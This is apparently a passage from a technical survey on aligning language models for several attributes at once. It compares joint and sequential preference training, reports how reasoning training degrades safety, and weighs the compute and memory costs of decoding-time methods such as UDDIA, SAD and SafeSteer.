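*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, the paper that introduced MORA, includes two comparisons of joint and sequential training among its baselines. Both use plain DPO on a version of Llama 3 that had not had preference training. The first adds sequential training to Huang and colleagues' experiment from the previous section, which used pools of 16, 32 or 64 replies. The prompts came from SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2.

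| Replies per prompt | Harmless, sequential | Harmless, simultaneous | Helpfulness win rate, sequential | Helpfulness win rate, simultaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.81% | 99.52% | 39.56% | 54.41% |
| 32 | 97.88% | 99.61% | 34.40% | 53.04% |
| 64 | 97.50% | 99.42% | 46.39% | 54.33% |

Simultaneous training produced models that were 8 to 19 points more helpful and about equally harmless. The win rates are consistent with a test of 805 prompts, which would make the sampling error of each a little under 2 points, so the gap is too large to be an accident of the prompts. The sequential win rates also varied more, spreading over 12 points with no trend. (The paper gives 63.14 as the average of the two scores in the second sequential run, but they average 66.14. The figure 63.14 also appears in the same table as the average for safety-only training.)

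All three sequential models were less helpful than the starting model, which has a win rate of 50% by definition. This is surprising because DPO for helpfulness alone reached 68.32%. According to the appendix, the earlier experiments trained for harmlessness first and helpfulness second. If this comparison used the same order, the models were less helpful than the starting model even after a full stage of helpfulness training. If safety came last, the models may have learned to refuse too much. Either way, the comparison covers only one order.

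The second comparison used SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback, and joint training had no clear advantage. Simultaneous DPO produced 56.15% harmless replies and a helpfulness win rate of 71.05%. The sequential runs are the plain DPO baselines from the comparison with OrthAlign. Training for harmlessness and then helpfulness gave almost the same results as joint training on both attributes, or did 10 points better on harmlessness if the higher of the two published figures is correct. Training for helpfulness first gave a harmless reply rate 19 points higher than joint training and a win rate 9 points lower. Because the strengths were not tuned, we can't tell whether this order reaches a better frontier between harmlessness and helpfulness or another point on the same one.

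*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* reports a better-controlled comparison on a much smaller model (135 million parameters). The researchers used IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, to train the model on several datasets, either pooled or one after another. Both procedures used the same data and hyperparameters, with three seeds for each configuration. The sequential and pooled models ranked the replies differently in only 1.3% to 3.0% of held-out pairs, a measurable difference but a small one relative to the variation between repeated runs. However, models that rank fixed pairs alike can still write different replies, and the rankings would also match if neither procedure had changed the model much.

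### Fifteen objectives

Tests with only two objectives may not reveal the drawbacks of training on many in sequence. In *STAGE*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 15 objectives, including ethical compliance, accuracy, candor and creativity. They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Llama 3 8B Instruct on all the objectives at once, on one at a time, and with their method, STAGE, which adds objectives gradually and keeps the earlier ones active.

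STAGE starts with a 50-step trial on all 15 objectives to rank them by difficulty. The main training begins with the hardest objective alone. STAGE adds the next one when every active reward is close to its best value in the current stage, or after 100 steps. It weights each active reward $r$, which lies between 0 and 1, in proportion to $\exp(1 - r)$, so the weakest attribute can get up to 2.7 times the weight of the strongest. By the end, all 15 objectives are active, as in joint training.

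The table shows average scores on 16 tests.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.78 | 52.38 |
| One objective at a time | 6.63 | 23.05 |
| One objective at a time, reverse order | 5.23 | 14.83 |
| All objectives at once | 39.32 | 57.59 |
| Objectives added gradually (STAGE) | 44.81 | 62.93 |

Forgetting probably does not fully explain why the sequential models collapsed. On nine classification tests, the untrained Qwen model scored 47% to 52%, about what guessing would achieve with two possible answers. After sequential training, it scored 3% to 9%. It probably stopped giving usable answers on these tests, since its score on a test of open-ended replies rose from 3.25 to 6.09. The training algorithms also differed, as the sequential method adapted a relative of DPO and the joint runs used PPO. The sequential method also split the data by source because there was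 no separate dataset for each objective.

The comparison between STAGE and simultaneous training is cleaner because both use PPO. But on Qwen, STAGE's entire lead comes from two tests based on OR-Bench, which measures excessive refusal. Without those tests, simultaneous training averages 40.7 and STAGE averages 40.3. On Llama, removing them shrinks STAGE's lead from 5.3 points to 1.1.

Even the gains on OR-Bench may come more from the adaptive weights than from adding objectives gradually. On Qwen, simultaneous training scored 54.32 and 5.45 on the two tests, and STAGE scored 88.95 and 63.92. A version with the adaptive weights but without STAGE's rules for timing and order scored 88.24 and 51.47. Tong and colleagues list simultaneous training with adaptive weights as a control for future work. They also note that each result comes from a single run and that language models did the judging.

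### What a second stage does to the first

Bhandari and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on four pairs of objectives in two stages of DPO, one objective per stage. They ran each pair in both orders and measured both objectives after each stage. They did not train on both objectives at once, so their study measures forgetting and transfer within a sequence but cannot show whether joint training would do better.

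Two of the attribute pairs were helpfulness and harmlessness, one from HH-RLHF and one from PKU-SafeRLHF, where many of the reply pairs for harmlessness contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe reply. The other two were verbosity and coherence from HelpSteer2, and instruction following and honesty from UltraFeedback. The margin for each held-out pair of replies is the difference inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, always with the original model as the reference. A positive margin means training has strengthened the model's preference for the better reply. "Accuracy" in the table is the share of reply pairs with a positive margin, so 50% means no overall change from the original model. Arrows show the change from the end of the first stage to the end of the second.

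| Data | Trained first, then second | First objective, average margin | First objective, accuracy | Second objective, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 0.93 → 0.71 | 67.0% → 61.4% | 38.1% → 57.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 0.73 → 0.23 | 66.1% → 55.4% | 41.1% → 59.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, coherence | 4.05 → 3.78 | 86.1% → 80.1% | 51.2% → 59.8% |
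| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, verbosity | 0.93 → 0.72 | 66.0% → 57.0% | 45.3% → 83.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 14.07 → 16.93 | 95.6% → 95.9% | 51.4% → 58.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 0.62 → 1.23 | 67.3% → 57.4% | 73.5% → 95.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, honesty | 8.20 → 15.11 | 85.1% → 87.8% | 84.3% → 86.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, instruction following | 5.33 → 13.11 | 82.4% → 84.1% | 85.8% → 87.9% |

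The second stage did not always weaken the objective trained first. On HH-RLHF, the harmlessness margin fell by 23.6% when harmlessness was trained first, and the helpfulness margin fell by 68.8% when helpfulness was trained first. On PKU-SafeRLHF, training for helpfulness strengthened harmlessness. On UltraFeedback, training on either objective raised the other to at least 84% before the model was trained on it, so the two hardly count as separate attributes.

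Training order had little effect on final accuracy, despite the drops of 23.6% and 68.8%. The two HH-RLHF models ended with similar accuracy on harmlessness (61.4% and 59.7%) and helpfulness (57.8% and 55.4%). Across all four datasets, reversing the order changed no final accuracy by more than 3.8 points. This fits Wachi and colleagues' theorem, which predicts the same result in both orders here because $\beta$ was 0.3 in both stages and the reference model changed between them. Each run used only one seed, though, so chance could have hidden or created differences of a few points.

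On HH-RLHF, each objective reached 66% or 67% when trained alone but ended between 55% and 61% after both stages. Some of that loss may come from having to satisfy two objectives, which would also lower scores under joint training.

Average margins can also be misleading, because large gains on a minority of pairs can raise the average even as many other pairs get worse. When helpfulness was trained first on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin doubled during harmlessness training while helpfulness accuracy fell by 10 points.

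Bhandari and colleagues scored each pair by the difference in average log-probability per token, so that long replies would not dominate. They then divided the pairs into quarters by their scores after the first stage. When helpfulness came first on HH-RLHF, 39.3% of helpfulness pairs improved in the second stage, although the average score fell. The highest-scoring quarter lost the most (0.093 on average), while the lowest-scoring quarter hardly changed. On UltraFeedback, the highest-scoring quarter gained the most, by 0.81 in one training order and 1.03 in the other.

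Bhandari and colleagues conclude that later training acts selectively. Shrinking or stretching every score by the same proportion could produce much the same pattern, because it changes the largest scores most. The choice of measure can also reverse the result. After coherence training, the average margin for verbosity was 6.7% lower, but the per-token score had improved for 60.9% of the verbosity pairs.

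They also tested whether the second stage directly opposed the first by comparing the gradients of the two objectives' losses during the second stage. The cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is −1 for opposite directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged between −0.007 and 0.028 in the eight runs. They propose that the drops in performance came from indirect drift or from one objective having a stronger signal, but call the evidence only suggestive.

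The gradients do not rule out direct conflict. Each has 84 million components, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.0001, so even −0.007 could be meaningful. Noise from small batches also moves the measured cosine towards zero.

A second check compared the second stage's weight changes with the LoRA weights at the end of the first stage. The two were also nearly perpendicular, but this is weak evidence about what the model had learned, because the check mostly compared the second stage's changes with random starting values. Treated as one long vector, the first-stage weights had a length between 48.8 and 49.4 in every run. LoRA normally starts from random values, and with the settings used here those alone would have a length of about $\sqrt{224 \times 32/3} \approx 48.9$.

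### Mixed and staged training at AI developers

Large developers face the same choice when they combine reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding and human preferences. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a specialist model for each of several domains and used the specialists to generate training data. It then trained the final model on reasoning, agent tasks and human alignment in a single reinforcement learning stage. DeepSeek says this balances the domains and avoids catastrophic forgetting, in which later training erases earlier learning, but its description of the method gives no scores from a staged version. DeepSeek also found that the best KL penalty varies by domain, with mathematics sometimes doing best with none. Separate stages would make it easy to use a different penalty for each domain.

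In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia took the opposite approach and trained on one domain after another, partly because checking code takes much longer than checking a mathematical answer, which slows down mixed training. The table shows the scores of their 8-billion-parameter model at successive stages. ArenaHard measures general response quality, and IFEval measures how well a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit.

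| After training on | ArenaHard | IFEval | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Coding (LiveCodeBench v6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example replies | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 |
| Human preferences | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 |
| Instruction following | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 |
| Mathematics | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 |
| Coding, then software engineering | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 |

Training on human preferences lowered the IFEval score by 20.7 points. The next stage more than restored it but lowered the ArenaHard score by 2.1 points, and later stages did little damage. Wang and colleagues explain that in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own replies, so useful old behavior keeps appearing and being rewarded, and that the rewards in different domains overlap. SACPO's theorem cannot explain the result, because these stages had no KL penalty to preserve earlier learning.

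Wang and colleagues got much worse results when they trained for instruction following before human preferences. For models that always reason before answering, they also kept the preference reward active during the instruction-following stage. A reply that broke the instructions scored 0, and one that followed them scored 1 plus a preference score between 0 and 1. Their staged method therefore used a joint reward where two objectives conflicted most.

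Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved further towards joint training in the successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2*. They trained on science questions, tool use and structured output together, after finding that this mixture did not lower any benchmark scores. They trained on instruction following first and human preferences later, the order that had failed before, and they argue that the best order depends on the model and its data.

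They acknowledge that a well-chosen order does not fully prevent earlier abilities from drifting, so they added a stage to recover losses. The model writes a reply, and a teacher for that kind of prompt, usually an earlier version of the model that was strong in the domain, rates each token by

$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}} - \log \pi_{\text{model}}$$

Training raises the probability of tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the model does. The model relearns several abilities in one stage from three teachers, one each for mathematics, human preferences and the mixed domains.

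Nvidia shifted its emphasis back to joint training in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). The main stage trains on all tasks with checkable answers together, which Nvidia says helps keep performance on individual tasks from dropping. Software engineering follows in a separate stage because its tasks take much longer to run, and training on human preferences comes last.

These pipelines show that both approaches can produce strong models, but the developers changed much more than the order of training between models. The main results for the two Nemotron-Cascade models also include no tests of toxicity, bias or privacy, so those attributes could have worsened unnoticed.

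### Reasoning training after alignment

Developers often turn an aligned chat model into a reasoning model through further training that rewards correct answers but not safety. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares such models with the chat models they came from. The table shows averages for models trained to imitate worked examples of reasoning.

| Test | Original models | After reasoning training |
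|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 41.9% |
| Toxicity, instructions forbid it | 13.5% | 40.9% |
| Stereotyped replies, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Stereotyped replies, instructions encourage bias against a named group | 26.6% | 19.9% |
| Stereotyped replies, instructions encourage bias in general | 1.8% | 6.9% |
| Personal data leaked, after examples of disclosure | 96.5% | 88.2% |
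| Personal data leaked, after examples of refusal | 22.4% | 82.7% |
| Refusals to judge simple moral scenarios | 0.5% | 82.7% |

Toxicity more than doubled, and instructions forbidding it no longer helped much. Examples also became less effective at teaching the models to protect personal data. Reinforcement learning for reasoning raised toxicity less, to 31.4% under neutral instructions and 20.9% when the instructions forbade it. Models with a larger KL divergence from the original tended to show larger losses.

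The damage was less uniform than the paper's summary chart suggests. The chart shows a decline in all six areas tested, but the results for different areas come from different training methods. Imitating reasoning, for example, reduced some kinds of stereotyping. Kini and colleagues' results show that alignment can deteriorate when later training no longer rewards it. They didn't test models trained on reasoning and alignment together, so the results don't show how much alignment joint training would preserve.

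### How the studies compare

None of these studies meets every requirement of a fair test. The DPO and IPO comparisons come closest because they use the same algorithm for joint and sequential training. In these comparisons, joint training was clearly better on one data mix, had no clear advantage on another, and made little difference in the very small model.

| Study | Joint arm | Sequential arm | What it can show |
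|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2 | DPO | DPO, one order | Which does better on this data at untuned strengths |
| Huang and colleagues, SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback | DPO | DPO, both orders | The same, and the effect of order |
| *Shapley-based Data Valuation* | IPO | IPO | Whether the two rank replies alike in a very small model |
| Tong and colleagues | PPO | A relative of DPO, both orders | Whether adding objectives gradually can work; the sequential arm is too different for a fair comparison |
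| Wachi and colleagues | Safe RLHF, with PPO | SACPO, with DPO, both orders | Whether a staged method can compete with a joint one |
| Bhandari and colleagues | None | DPO, both orders | How a second stage changes the first attribute |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | One mixed stage | None | That mixed training can work in a large model |
| Wang and colleagues | None | Five stages | Which abilities fall and recover along one sequence |
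| Yang, Liu and colleagues | None | Stages, some of them mixed | That a later mixed stage can recover some losses |
| Kini and colleagues | None | Reasoning training after alignment | What happens to alignment when later training does not reward it |

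## What balancing several attributes costs

Most comparisons of joint and sequential training report only final scores, not the computation each method requires. Researchers disagree about whether that computation should go into training or decoding. Shi and colleagues consider it impractical to retrain for every balance that users might want, so they balance the attributes during decoding. *Which Preferences to Train On?* objects that combining separate models only pieces together the intermediate balances, and it trains one model on those balances directly. Yang and colleagues' method, UDDIA, requires no training but slows decoding.

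These methods differ in how many training runs they need, how long decoding takes, how much memory they use, and how much fluency or usefulness the model loses. Reducing one of these often increases another.

### Training runs

If the attribute weights sum to one and vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible weightings for two attributes, 66 for three, 286 for four and 1,001 for five. The table shows how many runs each approach needs for three attributes.

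| Approach | Runs for one balance | Runs for all 66 balances | To add a fourth attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training for each weighting | 1 | 66 | Repeat the run for every balance |
| Training in sequence | 3 stages | 120 stages | Add a stage for every balance |
| Separate training, combined later | 3 | 3 | Train one more model |
| One model conditioned on the weights | 1 | 1 | Repeat the run |
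| UDDIA | 0 | 0 | Add a classifier and tune its weight |

The total is 120 stages if balances share early stages where possible. For example, all balances that give the first attribute a weight of 0.3 start from the same first-stage model.

Shi and colleagues report that a PPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model used three GPUs for 18 hours, or 54 GPU-hours. At that rate, 66 runs would take 3,564 GPU-hours and three would take 162. Their DPO runs used two GPUs for three hours, so the totals would be 396 and 18 GPU-hours. But if the developer needs only one balance and already knows the weights, a joint run takes a third as much compute as training three separate models.

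The table can understate the burden of adding an attribute. A new stage in a sequence may push earlier attributes past their limits, so the developer has to test them all again and perhaps repeat a stage. Separate training leaves the existing models unchanged, but if the weights still sum to one, going from three equal weights to four reduces each existing correction by a quarter.

A conditioned model receives the attribute weights in its prompt. MAESTRO, the method in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, puts an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the user's question and uses the same weights to calculate the reply's reward. The best weightings to train on depend on the attributes. Sampling mostly balanced weightings worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humor and helpfulness it left the model with hardly any range of trade-offs. Sampling near the extremes restored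 that range. MAESTRO therefore keeps adjusting its sampling towards the weightings that currently earn the lowest weighted reward.

MAESTRO used 8.95 GPU-hours, less than half as many as the most efficient competing method and a tenth as many as training a separate model for each weighting. It also had the best frontier on most tasks, with two or three objectives. The reduction in GPU-hours compared with separate runs depends on how many weightings the developer would otherwise train for. MAESTRO's method of selecting what to train on has a weakness, because a low reward can mean that the objectives conflict rather than that the model needs more training. In the earlier medicines example, a perfect model scores 1.0 when only one attribute counts but 0.75 when both count equally.

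### Decoding time and memory

UDDIA needs no training run because it adjusts the network while generating each token. The table shows the drawbacks of this approach for GPT-2 Large in the joint experiment.

| Method | Seconds per token | Memory (GiB) | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.05 | 4.50 | 71.4% |
| DExperts | 0.10 | 11.53 | 19.7% |
| PPLM | 1.40 | 5.59 | 70.9% |
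| UDDIA, debiasing only | 0.04 | 5.29 | 40.0% |
| UDDIA, detoxifying only | 0.70 | 5.36 | 28.3% |
| UDDIA, joint | 0.70 | 5.55 | 10.0% |

A 200-token reply would take 140 seconds with joint UDDIA, 20 with DExperts and 10 with the original model. UDDIA uses less than half as much memory as DExperts, which must keep two extra models loaded.

Treating both attributes together accounts for almost none of UDDIA's computational overhead. Adding the gender loss to the detoxifier increased memory use by 0.19 GiB and added no measurable time. Most of the slowdown comes from the gradient step that the toxicity loss requires at every token. The debiasing version was about as fast as the original model, partly because it looks up most gender ratings in a precomputed table.

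UDDIA's fluency threshold also affects generation time. If a text's perplexity exceeds the threshold, UDDIA rewrites it up to five times, with a weaker correction each time. For the detoxifying version, lowering the threshold from 40 to 30 reduced average perplexity from 26.9 to 22.6, but it raised the toxicity probability from 17.2% to 18.9% and the time per token from 0.59 to 0.70 seconds. One sentence in the paper reverses the effect on perplexity, but in the published results a lower threshold gives more fluent text. Across the thresholds tested, rewriting at most doubled the average time, partly because later attempts adjust fewer layers and run faster.

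The memory needed for separately trained models depends on where the developer combines them. A 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter takes 14 GB, so combining the logits of three such models takes 42 GB. Shi and colleagues reduce the total by using low-rank adapters, which share one copy of the base model. In a model the size of Llama 2 7B, a rank-16 adapter on every weight matrix in the layers has about 40 million parameters and takes 0.08 GB, so one base model with three adapters needs about 14.2 GB.

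Even with adapters, decoding still takes extra compute and memory. Each of the three versions of the model has to process every token, although they can run in parallel. Each also needs its own cache of the preceding tokens, which takes about 2.1 GB at 4,096 tokens in Llama 2 7B. Averaging the weights avoids the extra compute and memory because it produces one ordinary model, but the developer has to make a new average for each balance of attributes.

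Some methods leave the main model unchanged and correct its output as it generates text. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one called CAGE, in which each objective has a reward model that scores partial texts. At every token, a solver calculates how much influence each objective should have, given the influence of the others. The researchers call this training-free, but it requires trained reward models. Their theory also shows that the penalty for departing from the original model grows in proportion to the number of objectives, so adding objectives may weaken the corrections unless the user raises the weights.

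*Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) intervenes inside the network to steer helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together during generation, without further training. Its method matched or beat MODPO with much less computation. To make the comparison fair, the researchers adapted MODPO's parameters only once. MODPO normally trains a new model for each weighting, so this setup may understate its performance.

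### Correcting only some tokens or steps

Several methods from 2026 reduce the cost by intervening only where a correction seems necessary. Most of them address only harmfulness, so their results are not evidence that the cost of balancing several attributes is now low.

Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, restrict safety training to 50 tokens:

1. Find the direction in the model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and add it at every position. The result is a teacher that refuses everything.
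2. Let the teacher refuse harmless requests, and find the tokens it makes much likelier than the original model does. Keep the 50 that come up most often, such as "Sorry" and "illegal".
3. Let the model being trained reply to 100 harmful requests. At each position, move its probabilities for those 50 tokens towards the teacher's.

The first two columns of results show the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over seven tests. The last two show scores for general ability, averaged over five tests.

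| Model | Harmful requests, before | After | Ability, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% | 0.91% | 71.68 | 71.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% | 1.60% | 68.90 | 69.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% | 4.06% | 63.81 | 62.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% | 3.54% | 63.64 | 63.18 |

(Two published averages, 1.48% for Qwen2.5 after training and 63.61 for Llama-3.2 before it, do not match their individual scores. The table gives recalculated values.)

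SafeSteer used less than 1% as much data as earlier methods, and every model lost less than one point of general ability. Restricting the loss to selected tokens seems to help, since average scores on mathematics and coding were 0.4 to 3.9 points lower when the loss was applied to the whole vocabulary. But the safety gain was large only on the Qwen models. On Llama-3-8B, a competing method called BFPO reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded to 2.49%, with almost the same general ability.

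SafeSteer's results depend heavily on which tokens are selected. Selecting them from the original Llama-3-8B's replies yielded mostly line breaks and raised the jailbreak success rate on one test from 1% to 75%. The method also works only if the original model can already refuse. None of the 12 tests measures refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, which are the most likely side effect of imitating a teacher that refuses everything. Extending the method to social bias would be difficult because refusals have a recognisable vocabulary, while stereotypes use ordinary words such as "nurse".

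Text diffusion models offer another way to save. They start from a row of blanks and fill in or revise many positions at each step, so a safety correction can act on the whole text early on. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, do this with a method called SAD. At each step it compares the unfinished text with a list of unsafe examples and estimates which tokens those examples would put in the blanks. If the model gives a token probability $p$ and the examples give it $p_{\text{unsafe}}$, the new probability is proportional to

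$$p\,\Big(\frac{p}{p_{\text{unsafe}}}\Big)^{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ grows with the text's similarity to the examples. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.5 and the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.2 each. If the examples give one of them 0.8 and the other 0.05, the second becomes four times as likely as the first.

SAD reduced unsafe replies from 38.4% to 32.6% in one model, MDLM, and from 19.8% to 14.8% in another, LLaDA. The added time depends mainly on how many steps SAD corrects. LLaDA took 22% longer to generate each text when SAD corrected 64 steps and 59% longer when it corrected 192. Increasing SAD's list of examples from 100 to 5,000 changed the speed by at most 2.3%. Particle steering, which develops several drafts in parallel and repeatedly copies the best ones, took 29 times as long as SAD to reach nearly the same unsafe rate.

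In a separate experiment, SAD reduced the copying of training text. A developer could in principle cover both attributes by putting both kinds of example on one list, which would add little time. Yusuf, Jiang and Park did not test this, and a longer list may weaken the correction. MDLM's unsafe replies fell to 31.2% with 1,000 examples on the list, but only to 32.8% with 5,000.

SAD changes every unfilled position during the steps when it is active, including positions that were never at risk. In *The Tokens Strike Back*, Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026) add a filter and call the result SADDER. SADDER corrects a position only if the model's activations there are closer to the average for harmful replies than to the average for safe ones. The table shows results for LLaDA on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. "Best of eight" generates eight texts and keeps the one with the highest reward.

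| Method | Unsafe replies | Perplexity, harmless prompts | Perplexity, harmful prompts | Model evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.6% | 17.5 | 21.1 | 32 |
| SAD | 32.4% | 30.0 | 29.3 | 32 |
| SADDER | 29.4% | 18.4 | 42.1 | 32 |
| Best of eight | 19.0% | 19.5 | 20.5 | 256 |

SADDER almost eliminated the loss of fluency on harmless prompts but made replies to harmful prompts less fluent. SAD was sometimes safer, both on a second set of prompts, where 27.1% of its replies were unsafe against 29.9% for SADDER, and on another model, Dream. Best of eight removed about twice as many unsafe replies as SADDER with little loss of fluency, but it required eight times the computation, plus scoring each text.

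### The cheapest approach in different situations

If the developer can change the weights and wants one fixed balance, a single joint training run usually takes the least compute. It produces one model that runs at normal speed. If a published model already has one of the attributes, adding the other in a second stage may take even less compute.

When users want different balances, the best method depends on how often the list of attributes changes. A conditioned model takes the least compute for a short, stable list, since it needs one training run and one forward pass per token. Separate adapters are better for a list that keeps growing, because each new attribute takes one new training run. The developer can then average the adapters for speed or combine their logits, which takes more compute per token with each added attribute.

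Changing the relative weights of the attributes gets harder under every approach as the number of attributes grows. With 15 attributes, combining logits takes 15 passes per token, and averaging the corrections equally gives each one only a fifteenth of the weight. A conditioned model would have to handle nearly two million possible weightings if the weights varied in steps of 0.1, and the MAESTRO experiments used at most three objectives. A joint run with a fixed balance avoids these problems, but the developer still has to find a good balance.

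Without access to the weights, a developer can't train the model or use UDDIA. If the provider returns next-token probabilities, the developer can adjust them with smaller models. If it returns only text, the developer can only select among several replies, which multiplies the computation needed for decoding, or improve the prompt. *Aligning LLMs on a Budget* (2025) improves the prompt and compares methods at equal budgets for writing prompts and replies. Those budgets leave out the reward models, which the researchers consider small enough to ignore. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model to optimise the prompts.

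How much each method helps also depends on the quality of the reward. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that guiding the model during decoding improved mathematical accuracy much more than further training did, because a scorer can judge each step precisely. For objectives with noisier rewards, training on several objectives produced most of the gain. Toxicity and bias scores are noisy, so extra decoding time may improve them less than it improves mathematical accuracy.

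Training uses compute once, while the extra compute for decoding grows with use. UDDIA adds 0.65 seconds per token, so after about 300,000 tokens, or 1,500 replies of 200 tokens, it has added 54 GPU-hours, as much as one of Shi and colleagues' PPO runs. Their model was about nine times as large as GPT-2 Large, so for the smaller model, training would probably become the more efficient choice even sooner. UDDIA's approach therefore saves compute for experiments and rarely used models, but uses more than training would for a busy chatbot.
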